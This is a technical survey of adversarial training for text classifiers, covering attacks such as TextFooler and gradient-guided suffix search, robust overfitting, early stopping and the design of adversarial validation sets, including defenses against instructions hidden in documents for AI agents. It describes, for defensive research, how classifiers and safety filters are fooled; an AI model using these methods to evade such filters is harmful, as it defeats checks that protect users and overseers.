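# Adversarial validation sets and early stopping in adversarial training of language classifiers

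## Adversarial training of text classifiers and the choice of a checkpoint

A text classifier sorts text into fixed classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or harmful and harmless requests. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a small change of wording can make them misclassify a text. Developers commonly harden them through adversarial training, in which they build inputs that fool the model and then train it to classify those inputs correctly. A training run yields many versions of the model, called checkpoints, and the developers must choose one to keep. They usually attack each checkpoint with altered copies of texts held out of training, then compare the scores.

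Suppose a mail provider's spam filter blocks the message "Claim your free prize now". A spammer rewrites it as "Your complimentary award is ready to collect", and the filter lets it through, although it is still spam. The new message is an *adversarial example*, an input built to make a classifier err while its correct label stays as intended. The procedure that produced it, whether carried out by a program or a person, is an *attack*. Attacks that change the text in the same kind of way, for instance by swapping words or by adding a string at the end, form an *attack family*. A *threat model* specifies what the attacker may change, what they know, and what resources they have. In this example, the spammer might be able to reword anything except the link, see only whether a message arrives, and send up to a thousand trial messages a day.

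Suppose the provider tests the filter on 100 spam messages and it catches 90. Its *clean accuracy*, the share of unattacked inputs classified correctly, is 90%. The provider then runs a rewording attack, and 45 of those 90 messages get past the filter. The *attack success rate* is 45 out of 90, or 50%, because it counts only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. The *robust accuracy*, the share of all inputs still classified correctly under a named attack, is 45 out of 100, or 45%. Because every message is spam, the *false negative rate*, the share of harmful inputs that the classifier passes as harmless, is 100% minus the accuracy, or 10% before the attack and 55% under it.

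Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that the attack success rate leaves out inputs the model already misclassified before the attack, because an error on such an input may show only that the model is weak at the task. The measure can also make a weak model look better than it is, and Wang and Lin (2025) warn in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* against reporting it without the clean accuracy.

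### The objective and one training step

Most later work uses the formulation that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each input that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses over the data as small as possible.

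In each training step, the program draws a small batch of labelled messages and attacks each one against the spam filter, holding the filter's current weights fixed. It computes the loss on the attacked messages, using their original labels, and then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss. It has to run new attacks for the next batch because a message that fooled the filter before the update may not fool it afterwards.

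Mądry and colleagues justify training on attacked inputs on the grounds that the gradient for the outer problem is the gradient of the loss at a point that solves the inner one. In practice, an attack finds a damaging change that isn't guaranteed to be the worst. The training loss is therefore at most the loss in the formula, and can be much lower. A model may score well simply because the training attack was weak.

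### Why text is harder than images

The pixels of an image are numbers, so an attacker can add a little to each. The allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ is usually a small region around the original in which no pixel moves by more than some $\varepsilon$. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) searches that region. It computes which direction of change raises the loss, takes a step of size $\alpha$ that way, pulls the result back into the region if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

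$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ denotes projection back into the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would do little better. This evidence covers only images and a continuous search region.

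PGD makes small numerical changes to its input, which is impossible when the input is a word. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) gives this as the reason for moving the attack inside the model. A language model first turns each token, a word or a fragment of one, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and PGD can run on those numbers. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) did this early on, with a single gradient step, in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They described their method as "no longer intended as a defense", because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an outsider presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a variant that also learns from unlabelled text cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%.

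How far a perturbed embedding lies from real text depends on the size of the perturbation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The closest pair were 0.030 apart on the coordinate where they differed most, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour was 0.106. They used perturbations of 0.001, a thirtieth of the smallest distance. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped perturbed embeddings back to the nearest token and found that the text could come out unchanged even when the embeddings had changed substantially.

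Training on such phantom inputs could still help against real ones, but the results on text disagree. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, trained a classifier to spot instructions that an attacker has hidden in documents for an AI agent to read. They trained one version on perturbed embeddings and another on paraphrases written by a language model. Against attacks that adapted to the defended agent, the two versions gave nearly the same trade-off between security and useful work, though the one trained on paraphrases usually preserved slightly more useful work.

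Other comparisons favour real text:

- *SecPO* (2026) covers six ways of adding embedding attacks to the training of a generative model against the same kind of hidden instruction. Attack success ranged from 2.2% to 7.0%, against 1.8% for training on fixed text examples.
- Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that rank texts. One search-ranking model gave way to gradient-guided token swaps after 62 edits on average. Embedding PGD raised that to 76, and training on token swaps raised it to 178.
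- In Wang and Lin's benchmark, embedding PGD lifted the robust accuracy of a film-review classifier under a word-substitution attack from 6.6% to 8.7%.

Embedding attacks take little compute and are sometimes useful in training. However, they are a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint, because real attackers supply text, and a classifier that scores well on perturbed embeddings may not score well on adversarial text.

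### Attacks that produce real text

An attack that has to output words must search through a very large number of combinations. A 20-word message with five possible substitutes for each word has 6²⁰ versions, almost four quadrillion, since each position can also keep its original word. Attacks therefore take shortcuts, but one adversarial example can still require tens of thousands of runs of the model, according to *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021).

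*Word substitution* replaces some of the words in a sentence. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known example, TextFooler, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler estimates which words matter most to the prediction, then replaces them with close synonyms until the predicted label changes. It rejects synonyms that change the part of speech or alter the meaning too much. It needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores. TextFooler cut the accuracy of the language model BERT on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing about one word in six and querying the model an average of 166 times per review. Human judges checked samples for grammar, meaning and label.

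An attack's success rate depends heavily on how strictly it must preserve the input's meaning. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) presents A2T, a faster word-substitution attack with tight limits on what it may change. On the same short film reviews, TextFooler succeeded against 91.6% of inputs to an ordinarily trained BERT, and A2T against 20.9%. The paper attributes A2T's low success rates to those limits. A robust accuracy figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which attack was used and its constraints.

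*Suffix search* appends a string, often gibberish, to the message and tunes the string until the classifier errs. Howe and colleagues tested three versions on classifiers for spam, film reviews and other tasks. One tries random tokens, one uses the classifier's gradients to propose better tokens, and one builds the string token by token, taking candidates from a separate small language model and keeping those that push the classifier furthest towards an error. Because the original text is unchanged, the correct label usually is too, but the researchers checked a sample by hand for the tasks where their design did not guarantee this. Five rounds of adversarial training cut the gradient-guided version's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks.

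*Human-written attacks* come from people who read the classifier's output, rewrite the text and try again. A person can change the tone, put the request inside a story or switch language halfway, and can judge whether the text still has its intended meaning. These examples cost far more than automatic ones, so a team will have fewer of them. They also reflect the habits of the people who wrote them.

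Text attacks need a lot of computing resources, which changes the training loop. A2T generates its adversarial examples once before each epoch (a full pass through the training data) because the attack and the training together would not fit in one processor's memory. Howe and colleagues train in rounds. In each round, they add 200 new adversarial examples, built against the current model, to a growing pool. They then train on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data, and save the weights.

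### Picking a checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights. The provider in the invented case might have 20 checkpoints, and it needs three separate collections of messages to choose among them fairly. It uses the training data to fit the weights and the validation data to compare checkpoints and settings. It leaves the test data untouched until the choice is final, then uses them to calculate the figure it reports. For one collection of film reviews, the A2T experiments used 20,000 texts for training, 5,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing.

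*Early stopping* means keeping the checkpoint that scores best on held-out data rather than the last one. In ordinary training, a model that trains for too long can start to memorise its training examples, so the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, point out that in modern deep learning the validation loss often doesn't rise this way, and the best checkpoint tends to come near the end of training. But when they trained image classifiers adversarially, they found robust overfitting, in which performance under attack worsened on held-out data while still improving on training data.

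Adversarial training runs can be much shorter for text classifiers than for image models. The A2T models trained for one clean epoch and three adversarial ones, whereas Rice and colleagues trained image models for more than 150 epochs. Saving one A2T checkpoint per epoch would give only three adversarially trained versions to choose from.

The choice of checkpoint depends on what the validation set measures. Suppose one version of a spam filter has 97% clean accuracy and 52% robust accuracy, and a later version has 95% and 68%. Validation on clean messages would select the earlier version, which is the wrong choice if spammers are the main concern. Developers can instead choose a checkpoint or setting using an *adversarial validation set*, which consists of held-out adversarial examples. They may store these examples once or regenerate them for every checkpoint by attacking held-out texts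 again. "Adversarial validation" also names an unrelated technique that involves no attacks, in which an analyst trains a classifier to tell training data from test data. If the classifier succeeds, the two sets differ in some systematic way.

Developers can also use the same validation set to choose settings other than the checkpoint. Liu and colleagues varied the share of adversarial data in training and found that the best share depended on the application. It was close to zero for software-development tasks, where hardening greatly reduced usefulness and added little security, and considerably higher for banking. They conclude that anyone who deploys such a detector must tune the share on validation data that resembles the traffic the detector will receive.

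Choosing a checkpoint by its validation score is a form of fitting, because the score determines which weights are kept even though no gradient passes from the validation set to them. If all 20 checkpoints of the spam filter have a true robust accuracy of 60%, and the provider measures each on 500 attacked messages, chance alone moves each score by about 2.2 percentage points (one standard error). If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true accuracy, or roughly 64%. The real inflation is likely to be smaller, because checkpoints from one run resemble one another and are tested on the same messages. It grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the validation set gets larger.

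This is why the winning validation score is not a fair estimate of robustness, and why developers must not use the test set to choose a checkpoint. Rice and colleagues found that published results on images came from checkpoints picked using test data. When they instead set aside 1,000 training images for validation, the selected model misclassified 46.9% of attacked test images, almost matching the 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

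That comparison used PGD both to choose the model and to test it. It shows that 1,000 images were enough to represent other images from the same source. Checkpoint selection can also overfit to the attack. It may favour a checkpoint that resists the word swaps in the validation set but fails against an adversarial suffix, and testing on new messages with the same word-swap attack would not reveal this.

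## Whether robustness falls when adversarial training goes on too long

Robust overfitting, a fall in held-out robustness late in training, is well documented for image classifiers, but there is less evidence for text classifiers. One study tracked the effect directly, but only with attacks on embeddings, and another compared a few training lengths under attacks that produce real text. Other experiments, on images and on text, found no decline. Differences in how many times each model was trained on the same examples seem to explain much of the disagreement.

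### The discovery on images

Rice and colleagues found the effect when they repeated an experiment by Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They ran a fresh PGD attack on every batch, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The robust error (100% minus the robust accuracy) on the test images fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

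The schedule divided the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robustness improved suddenly after the first cut, then soon began to decline. Rice and colleagues then tried schedules that lower the rate gradually. Robust error still rose later in training, and the best checkpoint from each gradual schedule was worse than the best one from the sudden cut. The decline can also begin without a cut. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they started with a rate ten times lower, and in one run robust error began rising after the ninth epoch.

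On CIFAR-10, the checkpoint with the lowest robust error misclassified 13.9% of unattacked test images, and the final model misclassified 13.4%. A developer who validated on unattacked images would have seen a small improvement and kept the final model, even though it was less robust.

The size of the decline varied a great deal between datasets. It also depended on whether the threat model limited the change to each pixel or the total change across the image:

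| Images | Limit on the change | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | each pixel | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | total | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | each pixel | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | total | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | each pixel | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | total | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | each pixel | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
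| ImageNet | total | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The third column shows the lowest test error among all checkpoints, so chance makes those figures slightly too low. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so one standard error is about half a point, far too small to explain a rise of 8.2. The two ImageNet rises are less certain because Rice and colleagues produced them by training published models further, and the error varied widely from one epoch to the next.

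Larger networks had lower robust error both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained.

### Remedies that did not beat early stopping

If the model is overfitting, standard remedies for overfitting should help. Rice and colleagues tried five, tuning each one, on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. For comparison, early stopping gave this network a robust error of 46.9%.

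Two of the remedies for overfitting add a penalty for large weights to the loss. Models trained to the end with these penalties reached 53.0% and 55.2%. Two others are cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Models trained with them ended at 48.8% and 49.1%, respectively. All four methods left the overfitting in place at weak settings and made it harder for the model to learn the task at strong ones.

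The fifth remedy added 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The final model's error averaged 47.1%, about the same as with early stopping, but it varied by several percentage points between epochs even late in training. The best checkpoint from that run had an error of 40.2%. Of the remedies combined with early stopping, only this one clearly improved on early stopping alone. Choosing a checkpoint helped here for a different reason, since it avoided the bad epochs of an unstable run.

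A shorter run can also avoid the decline. Rice and colleagues trained one model for 50 epochs against a one-step attack, with a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero. It finished with a robust error of 53.2%, slightly better than the 53.7% of the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch run against the same kind of attack. They had to pick the number of epochs carefully, because too few left the model undertrained and too many brought the overfitting back. The developer still needs held-out data, but uses it to choose between whole runs instead of checkpoints. Developers usually fine-tune text classifiers on short schedules like this, with a learning rate that falls steadily towards zero, so some may be stopping early without calling it that.

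### Rising loss in adversarially trained BERT

The main study on text is *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu and Rao, 2023). Zhu and Rao fine-tuned BERT-base to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used the SST-2 dataset, setting aside a tenth of its 67,349 training sentences for validation and testing on 872 other sentences. The sentences average 17 words.

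Zhu and Rao used three training methods, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT. All three perturb the embeddings, so the model never trains on altered words. Each training attack took ten steps. They trained for up to 100 epochs and measured the loss on held-out sentences under a ten-step PGD attack (PGD-10).

For all three methods, the held-out loss rose throughout training, while the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few epochs. Rice and colleagues' image classifiers improved for about 100 epochs before getting worse, but BERT showed no such period of improvement. This is probably because BERT had already learned a great deal about language before fine-tuning and so needed very little time to fit the new task. Zhu and Rao saw similar curves with a second dataset of news articles and with DeBERTa-v3, a more recent model, though those runs lasted only about ten epochs.

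A rising loss doesn't necessarily mean more errors. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Suppose the model gives the correct label of an attacked sentence a probability of 0.45. With two classes that is an error, and the loss is 0.80. If later training lowers the probability to 0.02, the loss rises to 3.91, but the number of errors stays the same. Part of the rise could therefore come from the model making the same mistakes with more confidence. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would mean choosing the first one, which may not have the highest robust accuracy.

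Zhu and Rao ran each experiment only once, so they could not say how much the curves would vary between runs. They also plotted the curves only for PGD attacks on embeddings, because they wanted a result that did not depend on the design of any one text attack. They acknowledge that developers usually care about attacks on the text itself, and that robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to the other.

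### Attacking the training sentences again

Zhu and Rao attacked the training sentences a second time to find out why the held-out loss rose. PGD starts from a random point near the original input, so a new attack produces perturbations that the model was not trained on. Zhu and Rao expected the model to do worse on these.

For FreeLB and TAVAT, the loss stayed small and robust accuracy on the training sentences was close to 100%. InfoBERT did somewhat worse, with a loss that rose slowly but stayed below 0.8. Zhu and Rao concluded that the models had memorised the adversarial training data. The result suggests that they had memorised more than the exact perturbed inputs, because they could also resist new perturbations of the training sentences. This robustness did not carry over to new sentences.

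They then varied the number of attack steps from 0 to 30, again on the training sentences. The models stayed robust up to about ten steps, the number used in training. Beyond that, the loss rose sharply and accuracy dropped. Each step was small compared with the overall limit on the perturbation, so more steps also allowed larger perturbations.

The first test applies a familiar attack to new sentences and the second applies a stronger attack to familiar ones, so they detect different weaknesses. Rice and colleagues make a similar distinction for images. They reserve "robust overfitting" for a decline on held-out data under the same attack as in training, which no test on training data can detect. A stronger attack on the training data is enough to expose a model that resists only a weak training attack. A developer who validates on new sentences with the ten-step attack would catch robust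 overfitting but miss weakness to stronger attacks.

### Flooding

Zhu and Rao also tried to prevent the memorising. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the held-out loss at moderate settings, but it also reduced accuracy, and the loss still rose from epoch to epoch. At very high settings the loss fell over time, but accuracy stayed low. Weight decay, one of the penalties on large weights that had failed on images, failed here too.

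The method that worked was *flooding*, which stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level $b$. It replaces the original loss $J_0$ with

$$J = |J_0 - b| + b$$

With $b = 0.1$, a batch loss of 0.30 becomes $|0.30 - 0.1| + 0.1 = 0.30$, and training goes on as normal. A loss of 0.04 becomes $|0.04 - 0.1| + 0.1 = 0.16$. This value falls only if the original loss rises towards 0.1, so the next training step raises it. The training loss then hovers around 0.1, and the model never fits all of its adversarial training data.

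With $b$ at 0.1, the held-out loss stayed low and flat for all three methods over 100 epochs, and robust accuracy under PGD improved. Zhu and Rao tried values of $b$ from 0 to 0.5 with FreeLB and got the lowest held-out loss at 0.2. Higher values raised the loss overall but still kept it from climbing during training. This supports their explanation, because keeping the model from fully fitting the training data also removes the decline.

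It is less clear that flooding should replace early stopping. Zhu and Rao did not compare it with keeping an early checkpoint, and flooding also requires choosing a level on held-out data. The benefit was also less consistent on real text, where flooding helped two of the three methods against TextFooler and hurt the third.

### Training length and attacks on real text

Yang and Liu (2022) provide some of the missing evidence on real text in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, though they ran their experiments for another purpose. They studied prefix-tuning, which leaves a language model's weights unchanged and trains only a short series of extra vectors that the model processes ahead of the input at every layer. They used GPT2-medium, which has 345 million parameters, and a smaller version of the film-review data, with 6,920 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences.

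They first trained two versions of the prefix against perturbed embeddings, one limiting the perturbation of each word separately and the other limiting it for the sentence as a whole. In an appendix they compare models after 20 and 100 epochs under five attacks that change the text. The table gives the percentage of test sentences classified correctly. The versions are labelled A and B because the paper's own tables are inconsistent about which 100-epoch result belongs to which version. Swapping those two results would not change the broad pattern.

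| Attack | A, 20 epochs | A, 100 epochs | B, 20 epochs | B, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 93.6 | 89.5 | 93.7 |
| Word substitution (PWWS) | 34.7 | 30.6 | 32.0 | 30.5 |
| Look-alike characters (VIPER) | 22.4 | 7.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Paraphrase (SCPN) | 39.4 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 33.1 |
| Word and character edits (TextBugger) | 29.0 | 25.0 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| Same three tokens before every sentence | 7.0 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 9.0 |

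Stopping at 20 epochs helped against most of the attacks. Yang and Liu call the gains slight, but against look-alike characters they were 15 points in one version and 9 in the other. Against the fixed three-token string, stopping early helped a little in one version and hurt a little in the other. The robust accuracies in the table have standard errors of at most about 1.2 points, so the differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

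The shorter runs were three or four points less accurate on clean data, so, as with CIFAR-10, anyone who validated on clean data would have kept the less robust model. Yang and Liu chose 20 epochs because that took about as long as 100 epochs of ordinary training. They did not use a validation set to find the stopping point, and some other number might have given a better balance between accuracy and robustness.

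They also trained prefixes on attacked text, using one attack at a time. This allows a more direct test for robust overfitting, because the attack on the test sentences is the same one as in training:

- With word substitution, robust accuracy rose from 48.1% at 20 epochs to 55.1% at 50 and 56.6% at 100.
- With look-alike characters it rose from 53.3% to 63.6%, then fell to 52.2%.
- With paraphrases it rose from 54.6% to 62.9%, then fell to 59.9%.

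The 11-point drop for look-alike characters is the clearest sign in these experiments that a text classifier can become less robust to the attack it trains on. The three-point drop for paraphrases could partly be noise. The experiments compared only three training lengths, so the peaks in robustness could lie anywhere between 20 and 100 epochs.

The best training length also depends on which attack the developer measures. While the prefix trained on word substitution was still improving against that attack, its accuracy under look-alike characters fell from 42.1% to 35.0% and then 23.0%. Yang and Liu suggest that the model was overfitting to the kind of attack in its training data. A developer would have chosen the 100-epoch model using a validation set of word substitutions, but the 20-epoch model using one of look-alike characters.

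Training time may limit how many epochs are practical in any case. On this small dataset, an epoch on one GPU took 3.7 minutes with ordinary prefix-tuning, 17.7 minutes with embedding attacks, and 285 minutes with paraphrase attacks. With paraphrase attacks, 100 epochs would therefore take almost 20 days on one GPU.

### More data removed the decline on images

The first strong contrary evidence comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They used an existing image generator, trained on the CIFAR-10 training images, to make up to 50 million new images. They then trained classifiers on a mixture of original and generated images, always showing 50,000 images per epoch so that the amount of training stayed the same.

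Without generated images, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 55.2% at epoch 86 of a 400-epoch run and fell to 46.2% by the end. With 20 million generated images, the best epoch was 370, and the final model was as good, at 64.8%. Extending training to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy to 68.4%, and the best and last checkpoints differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues kept training at 400 epochs and changed only the number of generated images. The second column below is an estimate based on their usual mix of 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images per epoch.

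| Generated images | Times the model saw each one | Best epoch of 400 | Drop from best to last, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 9.2 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 4.9 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 1.4 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 0.2 |

The decline in robustness shrank steadily as the images became more varied, and it practically vanished at half a million images. All of these runs had the same number of epochs but differed in how often the model saw the same image, so the length of training alone can't explain the overfitting. The extra images helped even though the generator that made them had learned only from the original 50,000 photographs.

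Wang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about the cause of robust overfitting, though many believe that the usual datasets are too small for robust training. Their results fit that view. They kept early stopping as a default because it made a large difference with the original data and did no harm with the larger sets. Their experiments used images, so they don't show whether machine-written text would have the same effect on a text classifier.

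### Further rounds kept helping larger text classifiers

Howe and colleagues provide the contrary evidence on text. They adversarially trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and newer Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. The largest Pythia model is about a hundred times the size of BERT-base. The tasks included detecting spam, classifying film reviews and judging which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful.

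They first fine-tuned classifiers for three epochs on 20,000 clean texts, then trained them in rounds, adding 200 newly attacked texts to a pool each round. Each round used 1,000 training examples. Up to 800 came from the pool and the rest were clean, so the first round had 200 attacked texts and the fourth had 800. Once the pool held more than 800 texts, they sampled from it using a ranking that favoured recent texts and texts on which the model had a high loss. A text about 140 places lower in the ranking was half as likely to enter the training set.

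They also made the attack stronger as training went on, because an attack of fixed strength soon almost stopped succeeding. For GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search, the number of search steps in round $r$ of $R$ was

$$k = 8 + \frac{r}{R}\,(64 - 8)$$

In a run of eight rounds, the attack would take 36 steps in round four and 64 in round eight. The number of rounds ranged from 60 for the smallest models to five for the largest, so that each size used a similar amount of computing.

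After training, Howe and colleagues tested the saved checkpoints with attacks on 500 validation texts. Robustness kept improving with further rounds of adversarial training. On spam, the attack success rate fell below 5% for every size of Pythia model. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or rose. The improvement also held under a GCG attack with 128 steps, twice the maximum used in training. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took more computation.

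This appears to contradict Zhu and Rao, but Howe and colleagues trained their models on far fewer examples. Zhu and Rao's models went through about 60,600 sentences 100 times, or roughly six million training examples. Howe and colleagues' longest runs used 60,000 examples in the adversarial phase, and their largest models were trained on only 5,000. In a 60-round run, the pool grows to 12,000 attacked texts, and each is drawn about four times on average. In a five-round run, the average is about three. These runs may have ended before overfitting could begin, and with only five checkpoints, a late decline would be hard to see in the largest models.

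### When early stopping matters

Whether long training reduces robustness depends on both the amount of data and the number of passes over it. Wang and colleagues found a large decline when the model saw each image hundreds of times and a negligible one when it saw each generated image 28 times or fewer. Those numbers don't transfer directly to text. A pretrained language model can fit a small classification dataset within a few epochs, so a text classifier may start losing robustness much sooner than an image classifier trained from scratch.

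If the provider of the spam filter described earlier has 200,000 messages and goes through them twice, generating new attacks each time, the last checkpoint will probably be close to the best. With only 3,000 messages and 50 passes, an earlier checkpoint will probably be better. To check, the provider can attack a sample of its training messages again, as Zhu and Rao did, and run the same attack on held-out messages. If the filter catches nearly all of the training messages and far fewer of the held-out ones, it has probably learned most of what it can from that data.

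Stored attacks are likely to worsen overfitting. When the provider trains on the same reworded messages in every epoch, the filter can learn those wordings and remain weak against new ones. Fresh attacks avoid this problem, but they don't prevent overfitting by themselves. Rice and colleagues generated new attacks for every batch and still saw robust error climb, because the underlying images were the same. None of these experiments compares stored and fresh attacks under otherwise equal conditions, so the case against stored attacks rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

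All three conditions tend to occur together when people write the adversarial examples. A team usually has few of these attacks, stores them and trains on them repeatedly. Such a team has the most reason to save checkpoints often, even though it has the fewest examples to spare for choosing among them.

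## Building the adversarial validation set

A developer building an adversarial validation set must decide which texts to attack, whether to attack them once or repeat the attack for every checkpoint, how to check the labels, and how much compute to use. Almost all the evidence on these decisions comes from research on text, unlike the evidence on robust overfitting.

### Splitting before attacking

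An attack can turn one source text into many near-copies. Suppose the spam filter's provider makes five rewordings of each of 1,000 spam messages, then sets aside a random fifth of the 5,000 rewordings for validation. "Your complimentary award is ready to collect" might go into the validation set while "Your free award is ready to collect" stays in the training data. For each rewording in the validation set, the chance that the other four rewordings of the same message are also there is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so 99.84% of validation messages would be expected to have at least one near-copy in the training data.

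A filter that has memorised its training messages will probably also score well on close variants of them, much as two of Zhu and Rao's BERT models resisted new attacks on their training sentences. A validation set full of such variants could therefore hide the decline in robustness that early stopping should catch.

The remedy is to divide the source texts before attacking them, then attack each part separately. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, made by running twelve attack methods against three models. On one collection of comments from news sites, all twelve methods often succeeded on the same comment, so one comment could yield 36 near-copies. *TCAB* puts every version of a source text in the same part of the split.

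Messages can also be related without sharing a source text. "Hi Anna, your parcel is waiting" and "Hi Tom, your parcel is waiting" come from one template, and a filter that has learned one has in effect learned the other. The provider should group messages by template or campaign and keep each group on one side of the split. It can check for related messages it missed by finding the training message most similar to each validation message and reading the closest pairs. It should do the same for the test set.

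### Stored examples go stale

A stored set takes little compute to reuse and tests every checkpoint on the same messages, but the attack adapted those messages to only one model. A typical word-substitution attack stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so its examples often barely fool that model. A later model may classify them correctly and still be easy to fool with slightly different wording.

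*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* tests an adversarially trained BERT on both stored examples and new attacks. The researchers trained the model using the A2T attack, then tested it on 1,000 stored TextFooler examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT. They also ran new TextFooler attacks against both models. The datasets are long film reviews (IMDB), short film reviews (MR), business reviews (Yelp) and sentence pairs whose relationship the model must classify (SNLI). The table gives the percentage of examples or attacks that fooled the model.

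| Dataset | Stored examples, hardened BERT | Fresh attack, hardened BERT | Fresh attack, ordinary BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.0 | 66.0 | 85.0 |
| MR | 42.4 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Yelp | 12.8 | 57.9 | 55.9 |
| SNLI | 58.0 | 92.2 | 97.5 |

On Yelp, a developer using the stored examples would have seen the error rate fall from 100% to 12.8%. But the hardened model was no more robust than the ordinary one against fresh attacks. The stored examples came from texts that TextFooler had already attacked successfully, so those texts should have been easier targets than a random sample.

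*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) reports a similar problem with training on stored attacks, though for a generative model rather than a classifier. Penman trained small add-on networks that make a language model ignore instructions hidden in documents, and attacked them with GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search. In early attempts, training on a bank of stored GCG attacks blocked those attacks more effectively than new ones. The attack success rate fell to 28% at best and then rose again.

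Penman then switched to attacking the embeddings, computing a new attack at every training step. GCG's success rate on 50 test items fell from 72% to 14%. Recomputing the attack may not explain the whole improvement, because the kind of attack also changed. After 100 more training steps, GCG succeeded on nine items instead of seven, and only two items were in both groups. The overall rate had barely changed, but GCG was succeeding on mostly different items, which is a reason to attack each checkpoint separately.

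### Unfair comparisons between models

Many stored sets keep only the examples that fooled a particular model. That model gets every one of them wrong by construction, which makes it look worse than other models. Suppose spam filters A and B each miss 400 of 1,000 reworded spam messages, including 250 that both miss. If the set contains only the 400 messages that A missed, A's error rate is 100% and B's is 62.5%. If it contains only the 400 that B missed, the two figures are reversed.

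The same thing happened with real models in the *Adversarial NLI* dataset (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and uses it to judge whether a statement is true, false or undetermined. In the first round, people wrote statements to fool a BERT model, and the test set kept only the ones that did. BERT's accuracy on this set was 0%, while RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, reached 47.6%.

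The second round targeted RoBERTa, which this time scored lower than BERT. RoBERTa scored 19.3%, while a BERT model that had also trained on the first round's data scored 32.6%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. On ordinary test data, this RoBERTa was more accurate than the BERT model. RoBERTa scored above zero in the second round because Nie and colleagues had trained several copies and picked one at random for each attempt, so an example that fooled one copy might not fool another.

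Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this bias with 18 language models. They used each model in turn to remove easy examples from four ordinary validation sets, then ranked all the models on what remained. The rankings changed with the model used for filtering. When the filter came from the same pretrained model as the one being ranked, the ranked model usually fell several places and never rose.

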